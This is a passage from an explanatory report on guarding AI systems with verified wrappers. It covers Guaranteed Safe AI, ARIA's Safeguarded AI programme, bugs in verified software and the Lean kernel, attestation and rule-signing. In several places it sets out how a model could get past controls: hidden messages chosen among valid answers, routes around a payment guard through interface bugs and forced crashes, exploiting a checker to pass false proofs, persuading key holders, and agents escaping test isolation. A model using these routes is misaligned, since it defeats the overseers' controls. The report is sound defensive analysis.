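The contracts described so far stay close to what a guard can observe directly, such as a payee, a file path or a distance. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes covering much more. Nora Ammann, a co-author, summarises and defends the proposal in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*.

The proposal has three parts. A world model describes how the surroundings respond to the AI system's outputs. A safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier must prove, relative to the world model, that an output meets the specification before it takes effect. Ammann adds a monitor that compares the model's predictions with what happens, and a trustworthy backup that takes over if the two diverge.

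The world model need not be exact. It can leave some quantities open and put limits on them, so that it describes a whole set $M$ of ways the world might behave. One way to write the verifier's task is

$$\max_{\mu\in M}\ P_\mu(\text{harm within time }T\mid\pi)\ \le\ \varepsilon$$

where $\pi$ is the plan that the AI system proposes. The chance of harm must stay below $\varepsilon$ under every description in the set, including the least favourable. If the real world behaves like any member of $M$, the bound holds in reality. Ammann calls such a model a sound overapproximation.

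A braking guard that allows for any deceleration from 3 to 6 m/s² raises false alarms on dry roads, because it must assume the car may brake at only 3 m/s². Any larger model that allows for a range of conditions in this way will also raise false alarms.

A contract that limits outcomes could in principle cover harms that no list of forbidden actions would. For a power grid, it could limit the chance of a blackout instead of naming every command that might cause one. *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a later research plan by Ammann, gives the example of a specification that compares outcomes with what would have happened had the AI done nothing.

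### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Ammann names two critiques as the most substantial, Zac Hatfield-Dodds's talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* and Andrew Dickson's 2024 essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. Ammann's reply quotes Dickson at length. Dickson's central objection is that the proofs apply to "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world rather than to the world itself.

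Ammann accepts the premise but argues that a simplified model can still be true. For example, the claim that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees gives little information about its exact value, but a proof can rely on the claim if it's correct. The same argument answers Dickson's objection that a guarantee would need detailed data about the starting conditions, because an upper limit often doesn't require the data that an exact forecast would.

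The remaining dispute is whether reality lies inside $M$, and no proof within the model can settle that. On ice, a car may manage only 1 m/s², which is outside the range from 3 to 6. If $\delta$ is the probability that the real world falls outside the model, the total chance of harm can be as high as about $\varepsilon+\delta$. A proof with $\varepsilon$ at one in a million therefore gives little assurance when $\delta$ is one in a hundred.

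Ammann's runtime monitor is meant to catch this mismatch. It helps when the mismatch shows up early enough for the backup to recover, as when a warehouse robot starts to slip. But a monitor that measures the car's braking would detect the ice only after the car had begun to brake.

Ammann's own example of a good simplification is a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind, trained in simulation. The soft rubber of the bat was the hardest part to model, so the developers approximated it with three extra springs. The trained robot could beat some human players. Ammann acknowledges that nobody has certified how wrong the approximation can be, so the example shows that a crude model can be useful, but not that it can support a guarantee.

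#### Software and physical machines

Dickson points out that the engineers who verified the Perseverance Mars lander's software proved nothing about the landing, since a defective transistor could still have ended the mission. Ammann agrees that today's verified systems are simpler than the ones she has in mind and take a lot of labour. She expects AI to reduce that labour, and argues that secure software would be a large gain even if the method were never extended to physical systems.

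The part of her forecast about proofs has held up well. She cited a benchmark of formal mathematics on which success rates had risen from 26% to 63% in a year. Claude Opus 5.5 has since proved every theorem in the Lean version of VeriContest.

Dickson already expected AI to help prove theorems, and thought the main difficulty came earlier, in modelling and specification. The evidence that AI can help there is weaker, since GPT-5.5 failed on more than half of VeriContest's specifications. Ammann wants AI to assist human experts with models that people can audit, because full automation would let the AI's mistakes or deceptions into the guarantee.

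#### What kind of guarantee

Dickson accuses the proposal's advocates of promising failure rates of zero for complex systems in the physical world. Ammann calls this a false choice between certainty and guesswork. Some proofs establish a plain fact, such as that two subsystems never run at once. Others establish a bound on a probability, such as that a temperature has at most a 1% chance of exceeding 15 degrees. Weaker ones show only that an estimate would converge to a valid bound if the computation ran long enough. This rebuts the charge of promising perfection but doesn't address $\delta$, because a 1% bound depends on the model as much as a 0% bound does.

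Another objection is that guarantees will cover only short periods. Ammann considers this tolerable, since a system can run for a limited time and shut down unless the verifier clears it to continue. She points to the black-box Simplex design, in which the wrapper only has to confirm that a safe plan remains available. That works for aircraft that can circle, but less well where there is no safe state to return to, such as after a company has released a new organism or spread a rumour.

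#### Messages hidden in correct answers

A highly capable system might satisfy the specification and still do harm through its choice among acceptable answers. If 1,024 schedules all pass the verifier, the system can use its choice of schedule to send ten bits of information, perhaps to another copy of itself. Hiding a message in innocent-looking content is called steganography.

Ammann proposes that the system also prove that its answer is the only correct one. The system could then only give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit of information. Where requiring a unique answer is too strict, designers could limit the number of answers the system can choose from.

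The limit applies to each answer, so 1,000 answers could still carry up to 1,000 bits, about as much as a short text message. Free prose could carry far more. The restriction also excludes most useful work, because programs, designs and plans rarely have a unique solution.

#### Safety in an open world

Critics doubt that anyone can specify safety in environments full of unforeseen events. Ammann quotes the computer scientist Tom Dietterich's comment that "safety in an open world cannot be proved", because that would require a perfect account of one's own uncertainty. She replies that a specification can list the conditions a particular system must avoid without having to capture human values. People can also read the specification and object to it, which is harder with values that training has spread through a network.

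She also thinks the method is a poor fit for chatbots, because natural language is too open for anyone to specify safety formally. She says the same of problems that depend on what individual people will do, unless there are enough people for their behaviour to average out. That leaves domains with a solid science behind them and no chaotic dynamics, such as electricity grids, supply chains and some research processes. Truthfulness, manipulation and most advice fall outside these domains.

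Dickson thinks that a contract can't cover even simpler dangers, and that nobody should expect "provably-safe DNA synthesis machines". He argues that predicting how dangerous a virus is would require simulating a whole body. Ammann answers that a cautious shortcut would be enough to guarantee that a virus can't infect people. It would check each of the virus's proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells and show that none could let the virus in.

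The shortcut replaces an impossible simulation with a large but finite set of smaller ones. But it would block some useful gene therapies, as she acknowledges, and it is beyond current capabilities. It also has a specification gap, since a virus that destroys wheat without infecting humans would pass.

#### How far apart the two sides are

Ammann intends the method for AI systems capable enough to help criminals cause large-scale harm, or to copy themselves and spread, but not capable enough to discover new physics by thought alone and use it to escape. She proposes it as a way to contain these systems and doesn't claim it would make their goals good. She recommends it as one investment among several.

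Bloomfield and Rushby consider proposals for Guaranteed Safe AI speculative. They give them only one sentence and no detailed argument, but that sentence comes in a passage on avoiding faults altogether, which they regard as infeasible for machine learning. Ammann's version, with its verifier, monitor and backup, looks more like the guards they favour. The disagreement is mostly about the size of the world model. Bloomfield and Rushby trust a guard to locate an aircraft within a block of airspace, but nobody has yet shown a sound model of anything like a national grid with an AI system in charge.

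### What happened to Safeguarded AI

The largest test of these ideas is a British research programme called Safeguarded AI. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body for high-risk research, has backed it with £59 million. Dalrymple was the programme's first director. Ammann helped to run it from the start and later succeeded him, so she has a stake in the approach she defends.

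The original plan, published in early 2024, aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and to build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs. By April 2025, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025), nine teams were working on quantitative guarantees for applications.

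The programme then changed course.

| Part of the original plan | What ARIA did with it |
|---|---|
| Languages, software and proof checking | Expanded it into a general toolkit for verification |
| Machine learning for the gatekeeper (£18 million) | Cancelled it and moved the money to the toolkit |
| Applications such as energy networks and clinical trials | Let the first projects finish, dropped the planned second round and turned to cybersecurity |

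Dalrymple explained the cancellation in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, so he thought many of the abilities the £18 million was meant to fund would soon arrive anyway. Applications were about to close, and he thought it more likely than not that ARIA would have selected no team.

ARIA dropped the second round of physical applications for a different reason. According to the programme's page, *Safeguarded AI*, those projects were meant to demonstrate a way of offering AI with much less risk than a general-purpose chat service. This made sense if developers might hold back the most dangerous models, but ARIA concluded that events had disproved that hypothesis. In the revised plan of May 2026, Ammann adds that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely, and that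 the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient.

ARIA gave the speed and availability of AI as its reasons for the change, not a failure to model the physical world, so none of this shows that Dickson was right. But the change does move the programme towards the kind of problem where he and Ammann agree that formal methods work. For software, the world model is largely the meaning of the programming language, which people wrote down themselves.

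As of December 2026, most work in the new direction is still in progress. ARIA is funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million, on subjects ranging from containing AI agents to code that runs on millions of Android devices. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration in 2025 was a formally verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. The precedent is HACMS, a programme run by the American defence research agency DARPA. Its verified components withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board.

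ARIA accepts further proposals on a rolling basis. Teams work in eight-week cycles, and a separate group of attackers tests each verified system. The proofs have to hold "under clearly stated threat models and assumptions", which is weaker than a guarantee about the real world. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* puts the funding at £2.5 million to £3.5 million per team.

ARIA set 22 theoretical projects to work on languages for describing uncertain systems. They were meant to produce a single dissertation-length definition, which Ammann's May 2026 plan lists as still to be delivered.

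The physical applications have produced less than the original plan called for. One team working on pharmaceutical supply chains interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, modeled its processes mathematically and identified promising uses. It is now developing tools with industrial partners. ARIA has not reported any AI system running a supply chain or a power grid under a quantitative guarantee.

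Ammann hopes to return to such systems as the tools mature, and leaves open whether ARIA will invite more applications in 2027. The programme is based on the assumption that AI can speed up formal work without anyone having to trust it blindly. But she lists the models' alignment and reliability as an uncertainty, because how much AI helps still depends on them, though the method was supposed to make them less important. The programme ends in late 2027, and the claim Dickson disputes most, that people can model complex physical systems soundly enough to let AI control them, may well still be untested by then.

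## What must still be trusted when the model is not?

The payment agent's proof assumes nothing about the model, but it does assume that the guard's computer works, that there is no other route to the bank, and that nobody raises the budget while the model is running. The table compares a wrapper's assumptions with those of direct deployment. Direct deployment also requires working computers and honest staff, so its rows list only the additional assumptions.

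| Strategy | What has to be right | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Wrapped | Contract | It allows something its authors wanted to forbid |
| | World model and sensors | The road is more slippery than the model allows, or a camera misses a pedestrian |
| | Guard code | A bug lets a forbidden action through, or the check finishes too late |
| | Proof checker and compiler | The checker accepts a false proof, or the compiler turns a correct guard into a faulty program |
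| | Operating system and hardware | Other software alters the guard's memory, or a crash wipes out its records |
| | Fallback | It is unsafe itself, or takes over when no action can help |
| | Complete mediation | The model finds a route around the guard |
| | People who can change the rules | They make a mistake, or somebody deceives them |
| Direct | Training | The model learns something other than what its developers intended |
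| | Evaluations | There are too few tests, or the graders miss bad answers |
| | Match between evaluations and real use | Users ask for different things, or the model behaves differently when an input looks like a test |
| | Developer's account | It leaves out bad results, or outsiders can't repeat the tests |

A failure in any one of the eight parts can break a wrapper's guarantee, but these parts are easier to check than the model. Engineers can read a contract, test a sensor in the rain and try to get around a guard, while nobody can read a network's weights the way they would read a contract. The best evidence on which parts fail in practice comes from people who looked for bugs in software with machine-checked proofs.

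### Bugs around proved code

A distributed system keeps copies of the same data on several servers so it can keep running when one crashes. The servers have to agree on the order of changes even if messages arrive late, twice or not at all, and programmers often get the protocols for this wrong. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research prototypes whose developers had proved the protocols correct. The researchers spent more than eight months reading the code and running the servers with a tool that duplicated and reordered network packets and simulated disk errors.

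They found 16 bugs, none of them in the protocols. Eleven were in or around the "shim layer", the unproved code that connects the proved part to the network and the disk. Two were in specifications and three in the verification tools.

Some of the shim bugs could let a model get around a payment guard. Verdi used line breaks to separate commands, so a client could put a line break inside a command and make the server execute the rest as another command. If a guard sent its orders to the bank as lines of text, a model could hide a second payment in the reference field of an approved one. Also, if Verdi couldn't open its saved state when it restarted after a crash, it assumed that no saved state existed. A guard that lost its running total this way would start again from 0, and a model able to cause crashes could spend the budget over and over.

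One crash happened in code that Verdi's tools had generated from a proved program. A function ran out of memory when one server fell more than 500,000 requests behind the others. The proof covered what the function returns but not how much memory it uses.

The specification bug in IronFleet concerned repeated requests. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines so that the server no longer filtered out duplicates, and the changed program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about this and didn't consider duplicate filtering part of the property they meant to prove. The payment proof needs the same protection against duplicates from the bank, which must carry out each order at most once.

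The worst bug in the tools made every program pass verification. IronFleet's build tool reported success if the prover crashed, and the prover crashed because its package combined a 64-bit program with 32-bit libraries. The developers fixed these faults, which were not in the parts of the verifier that reason about proofs. IronFleet uses Dafny, the language in which Moon and Varshney later verified their agent framework.

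The proofs seem to have worked where they applied, though three prototypes are a small sample and undiscovered bugs may remain. Fonseca and colleagues also went through a year of bug reports for four widely used unverified systems and found 12 protocol bugs, with at least one in each system. They warn against comparing the overall numbers of bugs, because the unverified systems are much larger and have far more users.

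Compilers show a similar pattern. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues built Csmith, which writes random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers and compared the results, since a disagreement means at least one compiler is wrong. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs. Every compiler they tested, including CompCert, which has a machine-checked proof, sometimes produced wrong code without warning.

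Six of CompCert's wrong-code bugs were in its front end, which the proof didn't cover. In one, the compiled program compared −1 with another number as if −1 were unsigned, which turns it into a huge positive number. The same mistake in a payment guard could make the test $x>0$, which is meant to block negative payments, accept a payment of −5,000.

Two more bugs came from CompCert's description of the processor, which lacked a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction. CompCert could produce −44,432 for a field whose minimum is −32,768. The next tool in the chain caught the error. The proof relied on an incomplete model of the "world", which here was the processor.

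Csmith found no wrong code from the early-2011 development version of CompCert in about six years of computing time. No other compiler in the study did as well. Csmith's test programs contained no strings, floating-point numbers or recursion, so the result doesn't extend to those.

A recent test of a verified version of zlib, a data compression library, had a similar outcome. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) reports a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses. According to jmason.ie (2026), which quotes the post, 105 million runs exposed no memory errors in the application itself, and both bugs found were outside the proofs.

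### A proof about a model of the software

Sometimes the proof covers only a mathematical description that is separate from the running program. McCann (2026), in *Mechanized Foundations of Structural Governance*, describes such a system for controlling AI workflows, with 454 machine-checked theorems. When McCann compared the running software with the formal specification on random inputs, the 188th input exposed a bug in how the software handled permissions, which ordinary tests had missed. After the repair, more than 70,000 random sequences produced no disagreement. This is the developer's own account, but it is a good reason to test verified systems.

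The main safety theorem also doesn't establish that a program stops after a refusal. McCann's definition allows a program to act on the outside world indefinitely once a governance check has taken place, whatever the result. A program that asked once, was refused and went ahead anyway would satisfy the definition. McCann's pipeline does stop after a refusal, so this isn't a hole in the system. The proof is correct but the rule is too weak, as with the vacuous specification that Dafny accepted in the PocketFlow test.

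### When the proof checker is wrong

Everything proved in Lean depends on its kernel, and in the summer of 2026 people found several soundness bugs, which are faults that let the kernel accept a false theorem. One false theorem is enough to make a proof checker unreliable, because a contradiction implies every statement.

On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous unsolved problem about sequences of whole numbers. It exploited a bug in Lean's kernel. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction. Lean's developers released a fix within an hour of his report, according to the account quoted in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* on skybrian-links.exe.xyz.

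Users have two extra defences. Comparator is the recommended tool for checking proofs that may be dishonest, and nanoda is an independent implementation of the kernel. The table shows how they performed against five faults described in the Lean (2026) release notes.

| Release notes | Fault | Did a separate check help? |
|---|---|---|
| Lean, 22 July | The kernel overlooked stray variables in some definitions | Yes, comparator was unaffected |
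| Lean, 28 July | The kernel skipped a check on nested data types | Comparator didn't help; nanoda did, unless the proof also exploited a bug in nanoda |
| Lean, 21 August | The result of a comparison could depend on earlier comparisons | Yes, nanoda rejected both known exploits |
| Lean, 21 August | The kernel misjudged whether something was a proposition | No, nanoda accepted the false proof too |
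| Lean, 21 August | A counter could overflow and corrupt memory on machines with at least 18 GB free | Yes, nanoda was unaffected |

Two independent checkers should be much safer than one against accidental errors, because a false proof has to pass both. But an attacker can look for a bug in each. Kumar did this by combining the July bug in Lean with an unrelated bug in nanoda in a single proof.

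Another problem affected Lean versions up to 4.33.1, the August release that contained the last three fixes. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a tiny bogus proof that Lean marked as correct. The proof exploited a function that cuts pieces out of text, so Trail of Bits doesn't count it as a kernel soundness bug.

AI models helped people find or exploit this problem and the first four faults in the table. The same ability would help a model trying to get a false proof accepted.

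These bugs matter more when an untrusted model supplies the proofs. The model chooses what the checker reads, and training that rewards accepted proofs might lead it to exploit a bug. If developers prove a guard correct before deployment, an honest mistake is unlikely to have the unusual form needed to make the kernel accept an invalid proof. The known exploits were deliberate demonstrations and don't show that earlier results are wrong. Anyone who has kept the proofs can recheck them with the repaired kernel, whereas a developer who finds a flaw in an old evaluation has to repeat the evaluation.

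Researchers are also trying to prove the checker itself correct. *Lean4Lean* (2024) describes a version of Lean's checker written in Lean and proves things about parts of it, which exposed one soundness bug. Lean's developers believe this version doesn't share the fault found in both Lean and nanoda. The argument is partly circular, because Lean checks the proofs about its own checker, but a bug would have to survive in both checkers.

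### Keeping the guard intact

A correct guard is useless if the model can overwrite it. De Niz (2020), in *Runtime-Assurance for AI*, treats a component as trusted only if engineers have verified and protected it. For drones, he proposes running the untrusted controller in a virtual machine and the guard in a verified hypervisor. The hypervisor is a small program that runs beneath the operating system and prevents the controller from accessing the guard's memory.

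Memory protection doesn't prevent delay. If the controller keeps the processor busy, the right command may arrive after the drone has already crashed. The hypervisor therefore needs its own timer and enough time to send a safe command itself. If commands are due every $D$ milliseconds and the hypervisor needs up to $R_h$ to act, the controller has to finish within $R_c$, where

$$R_c\le D-R_h$$

With $D=20$ and $R_h=2$, the hypervisor has to take over if no acceptable command has arrived after 18 milliseconds. Someone must know the worst-case value of $R_h$, so the hardware's timing is also part of the trusted base.

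Isolation also has to work for agents that only use software. Several times in 2026, AI agents under test reached real systems from environments that were supposed to be isolated, though these environments were not verified wrappers.

### Evidence that a guard ran

Suppose a customer uses an agent that runs on someone else's computers. The operator claims that a guard checks every answer, but the customer can't see the guard. The customer then has to rely on the operator's account, just as they would if the model were deployed directly.

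*Remote attestation* can replace part of that trust. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) applies it to AI agents. The operator loads a public program containing the guard into an enclave, an area of the computer that the hardware isolates from the rest of it. The enclave computes a hash $m$ of this program, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the code. The operator then loads the private agent, which can communicate with the customer only through the public program.

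When the agent answers a request $x$ with a response $r$, the program computes a second fingerprint,

$$d=\mathrm{Hash}(x,r)$$

and the platform signs a document containing $m$ and $d$. The customer checks the signature, computes $m$ from the published code and $d$ from the conversation, and compares them with the values in the document. If everything matches, the published guard ran when the agent produced this answer, and nobody has changed the answer since.

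Jin and colleagues altered the guard's code 10 times, the signed document 100 times and the response 100 times, and the checks detected every change. Answers took about a third longer on average, and the computer cost 18.5 times as much per hour as a small ordinary one.

An attestation doesn't show that the guard is effective. One guard in these tests, a learned filter called Llama Guard 3, detected only 54% of unsafe messages. The other 46% could have reached a customer with a valid attestation. The filter also ran on an outside service, so the attestation covered the code that called the filter but not the filter itself.

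Because the guard is public, a dishonest operator can practise on a copy until the agent's bad answers get through. If the agent can run commands inside the enclave, it may be able to bypass the guard, so Jin and colleagues suggest letting operators supply only prompts, not executable code. The customer also has to trust the cloud provider, in this case Amazon, to measure the program correctly and protect the signing keys. Each attestation covers only one answer, so the same operator could still be running an unguarded copy of the agent elsewhere.

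Attestation is more useful for a fixed contract than these figures suggest. If the payment guard is public and a customer has checked its proof, a matching fingerprint shows that this guard handled the order. It doesn't show whether the budget was sensible or whether the agent had another way to reach the bank.

### Who may change the rules

Someone must be able to raise the payment agent's budget so that the company doesn't need new software every year, but that person can also remove the protection altogether.

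*Governable AI* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes an enforcement system designed to withstand an AI that has unlimited intelligence and the worst intentions and knows the full source code. The AI's commands go to a separate device that checks them against rules and replaces any that break one. The device accepts new rules only with a valid digital signature. People sign the rules with a key stored on a special USB device, using a terminal that stays offline and is switched off when not in use. A second terminal is used to sign changes to the enforcement software.

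Wang and colleagues conclude that the design handles mistakes, manipulation and active attacks by the AI. They assume that the AI runs on different hardware from the system it controls, that it can attack only through software and networks, and that people can write rules that would prevent catastrophe if fully enforced. With the last assumption, they set aside the specification gap, which is the hardest part for most tasks.

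Signatures prevent forgery, but the person holding the key can still sign a bad rule. Even a very intelligent AI can't guess a 256-bit key, but it may be able to convince the person holding the USB device that a rule is outdated. Requiring several people to sign would make this harder, as would a delay before new rules take effect. The people who sign also need to understand what they are signing. In this design, they write rules in something close to ordinary language and software translates them into formal ones, so a mistranslated rule would also get a valid signature.

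### Has trust shrunk or only moved?

A wrapper's trusted base can contain an enormous amount of code if, like Tether's, it includes a whole operating system kernel. But a model deployed without a wrapper also runs on an operating system, and its developers can change the model as easily as a company can change a budget. The wrapper mostly adds the contract, the guard and the barriers that enforce complete mediation to what must be trusted. In return, the safety argument no longer depends on the model's weights, training or evaluations.

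For the payment agent, the company has to trust a few lines of code and a list of payees instead of billions of numbers that nobody can interpret. Engineers also have a good idea of where to look for bugs, because the faults that Fonseca and colleagues found were concentrated in interface code that typically runs to a few hundred lines. A bug fixed there stays fixed when the company changes models.

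The same permanence helps attackers, because they can exploit a flaw in a guard every time and in every copy until somebody fixes it. A small trusted base is therefore much less useful if nobody inspects it. The bugs in verified systems persisted in code their developers could have read at any time.

If the guard depends on another learned model, it only slightly reduces the trust required, because that model must now be trusted instead. For example, a car's braking guard may rely on a neural network to locate pedestrians.

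## How much does a wrapper lower the probability of failure?

Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in 100 uses, and its guard misses one dangerous answer in 1,000 during tests. Multiplying these rates correctly predicts that a dangerous answer gets through once in 100,000 uses only if the guard catches the model's real mistakes as reliably as it caught the test cases, which engineers usually can't show. A similar multiplication is valid, however, if the guard is so simple that it may have no critical flaw.

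### Why failure rates don't multiply

Consider two programs that each fail on one demand in 1,000. If their failures were independent, both would fail together once in a million demands. But suppose that 1% of demands are hard, and that each program fails on a tenth of the hard ones and on none of the others. Each still fails on one demand in 1,000 overall, but they fail together on

$$0.01\times 0.1\times 0.1=10^{-4}$$

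of all demands, which is 100 times as often as the multiplication suggests.

In general, let $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ be the two programs' chances of failing on a particular demand. These chances vary from demand to demand, and

$$P(\text{both fail})=P(A\text{ fails})\,P(B\text{ fails})+\mathrm{Cov}(\theta_A,\theta_B)$$

The covariance is positive when the demands that are hard for one program tend to be hard for the other. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) cites careful experiments in which separately developed programs did not fail independently. A second program still helped on average, but the experiments don't show how much it would help in a particular system. Measuring the covariance seems to be about as hard as measuring the failure rate of the whole system.

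Some safety assessors therefore use pessimistic failure rates for both programs and hope that this makes up for the dependence. In the example above, they would have to assume that each program fails once in 100 demands, ten times the true rate. They could not learn that they needed to assume such a high rate by testing the two programs separately.

### Sizewell B and the possibly perfect guard

One of the two authors met this problem in the early 1990s, during the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. Either of two protection systems can shut down its reactor on its own. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of software, partly because it also tests its own hardware. Nobody thought it plausible to claim that so much software was free of faults, so the requirement was that it fail on no more than one demand in 1,000. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler,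 and its engineers might reasonably argue that its design has no faults. A regulator would not accept that as certain, but might accept it as very probable.

Littlewood and Rushby replace the second failure rate with this probability. They call a component "perfect" if it will never fail critically, however long it is used. For a wrapper, let $p_A$ be the probability that the model's output on a random demand would cause harm if it took effect. Let $p_B$ be the probability that the guard contains any flaw that could let such an output through. One can think of $p_B$ as the share of flawed guards among all those that similar teams might have built for the same job with the same methods.

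The wrapped system fails only if the model fails and the guard doesn't stop the output. A guard without flaws always stops it, so only one combination of events can lead to a failure:

$$P(\text{system fails})=P(\text{system fails}\mid A\text{ fails},B\text{ flawed})\;P(A\text{ fails},B\text{ flawed})$$

Nobody knows how often a flawed guard would miss the model's failures. The proof assumes the worst, which is that it misses all of them, so the first factor is at most 1. This leaves

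$$P(\text{system fails})\le P(A\text{ fails}\mid B\text{ flawed})\;P(B\text{ flawed})$$

The last step is to replace the first factor by $p_A$. Whether the guard has a flaw is settled before the demand arrives and doesn't change from one demand to the next. Learning that the guard is flawed therefore gives no information about whether the model will fail on this demand, and

$$P(\text{system fails})\le p_A\times p_B$$

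Hard demands no longer matter, because the proof already assumes that a flawed guard fails on every demand that defeats the model.

The result is useful only if the guard has a real chance of being perfect. A learned filter that misses some unsafe messages is certainly flawed, so $p_B=1$ and the bound is no better than $p_A$. The bound also depends on what counts as a failure. If the payment guard must prevent all fraud, it is certainly flawed, since it can't detect an invoice for goods that never arrived. If it only has to keep spending within the budget, $p_B$ may be very small.

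### Ten expected failures, but probably none

Take $p_A=10^{-2}$ and $p_B=10^{-3}$. The bound is $10^{-5}$ per demand, or 10 expected failures in a million demands.

With probability 0.999, the guard has no flaw and blocks every harmful output. With probability 0.001, it has a flaw and could let through up to about 10,000 harmful outputs, since the model fails on about that many of the million demands. The average number of failures, weighted by these probabilities, is therefore up to about ten, but the operator will most likely see none, because the chance of any failure is at most one in 1,000.

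A system that failed independently on each demand with probability $10^{-5}$ would have the same average, but its chance of completing a million demands without a failure would be only about 0.005%, compared with at least 99.9% for the wrapped model. Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013) warn about this difference in *Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand*. If $F$ is the system's unknown failure probability, the chance of surviving $n$ demands is $E[(1-F)^n]$, which generally differs from $(1-E[F])^n$.

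The difference also affects what an operator should do after a failure. In the system with independent failures, one failure in a million demands would be better than expected. In the wrapped system, one failure proves that the guard is flawed, so the operator should stop relying on it until somebody finds the flaw.

### Uncertainty about the two probabilities

Nobody knows $p_A$ or $p_B$ exactly, and doubts about one often go with doubts about the other. If testers trace a model's failure to a misinterpreted requirement, they may wonder whether the people who built the guard misinterpreted it too.

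Suppose there is a 1% chance of such a shared misunderstanding, in which case the model always fails and the guard never stops it. The system's failure probability is then at least 1%, however good both components are otherwise. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a separate term $C$ for causes that affect both components:

$$P(\text{system fails})\le C+(1-C)\,P_A\,P_B$$

Here $P_A$ and $P_B$ are the assessor's average estimates, excluding the shared causes. Littlewood and Rushby think a very small $C$, such as $10^{-7}$, could be plausible for a well-designed system. But they suggest $10^{-5}$, the limit that British nuclear assessors use for claims about common causes, so that $C$ can also cover any other dependence between the estimates.

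With $P_A=10^{-3}$ and $P_B=10^{-2}$, the bound is about $2\times 10^{-5}$. A textbook chapter, *Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, repeats the calculation with a guard that is ten times less likely to be flawed and gets $1.1\times 10^{-5}$. The bound falls by less than half because most of what remains comes from $C$.

Littlewood and Povyakalo have another method, which requires no estimate of $C$ or of how the assessor's doubts are related. If the assessor has doubt $\alpha_A$ that the model's failure probability is below $p_A$, and doubt $\alpha_B$ that the guard's probability of being flawed is below $p_B$, then

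$$P(F<p_A\,p_B)>1-(\alpha_A+\alpha_B)$$

The assessor multiplies the bounds on the model's and the guard's failure probabilities, then adds the doubts about each bound. For example, 300 failure-free uses give 95% confidence that the model's failure probability is below $10^{-2}$. If engineers are also 95% confident that $p_B$ is below $10^{-3}$, they can be 90% confident that the system fails less than once in 100,000 uses. Supporting the same claim by testing the model alone would take about 230,000 failure-free uses. The wrapper saves nearly all of that testing, but only if the engineers have good grounds for their confidence in the guard.

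The remaining 10% of doubt can raise the average failure probability to as much as 5%. With nothing else known, the two 5% doubts might refer to the same bad case, in which the model always fails and the guard is certainly flawed. If the assessor can rule out values of $p_A$ above 0.1 and of $p_B$ above 0.01, the average falls to at most $6\times 10^{-5}$, so bounding the worst case can be more valuable than improving the best estimate.

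### Guards that are almost perfect

Failure-free tests can't show that a guard is perfect, because a guard that fails once in a billion demands would almost certainly pass them too. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, therefore use "quasi-perfection", which means that the guard's probability of failure on demand is at most a tiny $\varepsilon$. They suggest choosing $\varepsilon$ so that a failure is unlikely over the system's whole life. If a reactor needs its protection system twice a year for 50 years, that is 100 demands, and a guard that is quasi-perfect with $\varepsilon=10^{-4}$ has at least a 99% chance of never failing.

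If $p_B$ now stands for the probability that the guard is not quasi-perfect, the bound becomes

$$P(\text{system fails})\le \varepsilon(1-p_B)+p_A\,p_B$$

The first term covers a quasi-perfect guard, which fails on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of demands. The second is unchanged from the earlier bound and covers a guard that misses everything the model gets wrong. With $\varepsilon=10^{-6}$ and the earlier values of $p_A$ and $p_B$, the bound rises only from $10^{-5}$ to about $1.1\times 10^{-5}$.

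In return, tests become much more informative. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, $\varepsilon=10^{-6}$ and the assessor starts out either 22% or 90% confident that the guard is perfect. The table shows the highest probability of a flaw still consistent with the assessor's beliefs after a given number of failure-free tests.

| Failure-free tests | Not perfect (22% start) | Not quasi-perfect (22% start) | Not perfect (90% start) | Not quasi-perfect (90% start) |
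|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.765 | 0.765 | 0.047 | 0.047 |
| 100,000 | 0.760 | 0.741 | 0.028 | 0.025 |
| 10 million | 0.760 | 0.00014 | 0.028 | 0.0000013 |

Increasing the number of tests from 100,000 to 10 million does not strengthen the claim of perfection, but it almost settles the claim of quasi-perfection. The improvement comes only when the number of tests is well above $1/\varepsilon$, which is a million here. That many tests may be feasible for a guard that checks payment records in software, but not for one that has to stop a car.

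### Monitors that raise false alarms

A guard can also fail by stopping something harmless. Littlewood and Rushby analyse this for systems in which one component works continuously and a monitor can raise an alarm. Because there are no separate demands, they use failure rates per hour:

$$\text{missed dangers}\le m_1+f_A\,p_1\qquad\qquad \text{false alarms}\le m_2+f_B\,p_2$$

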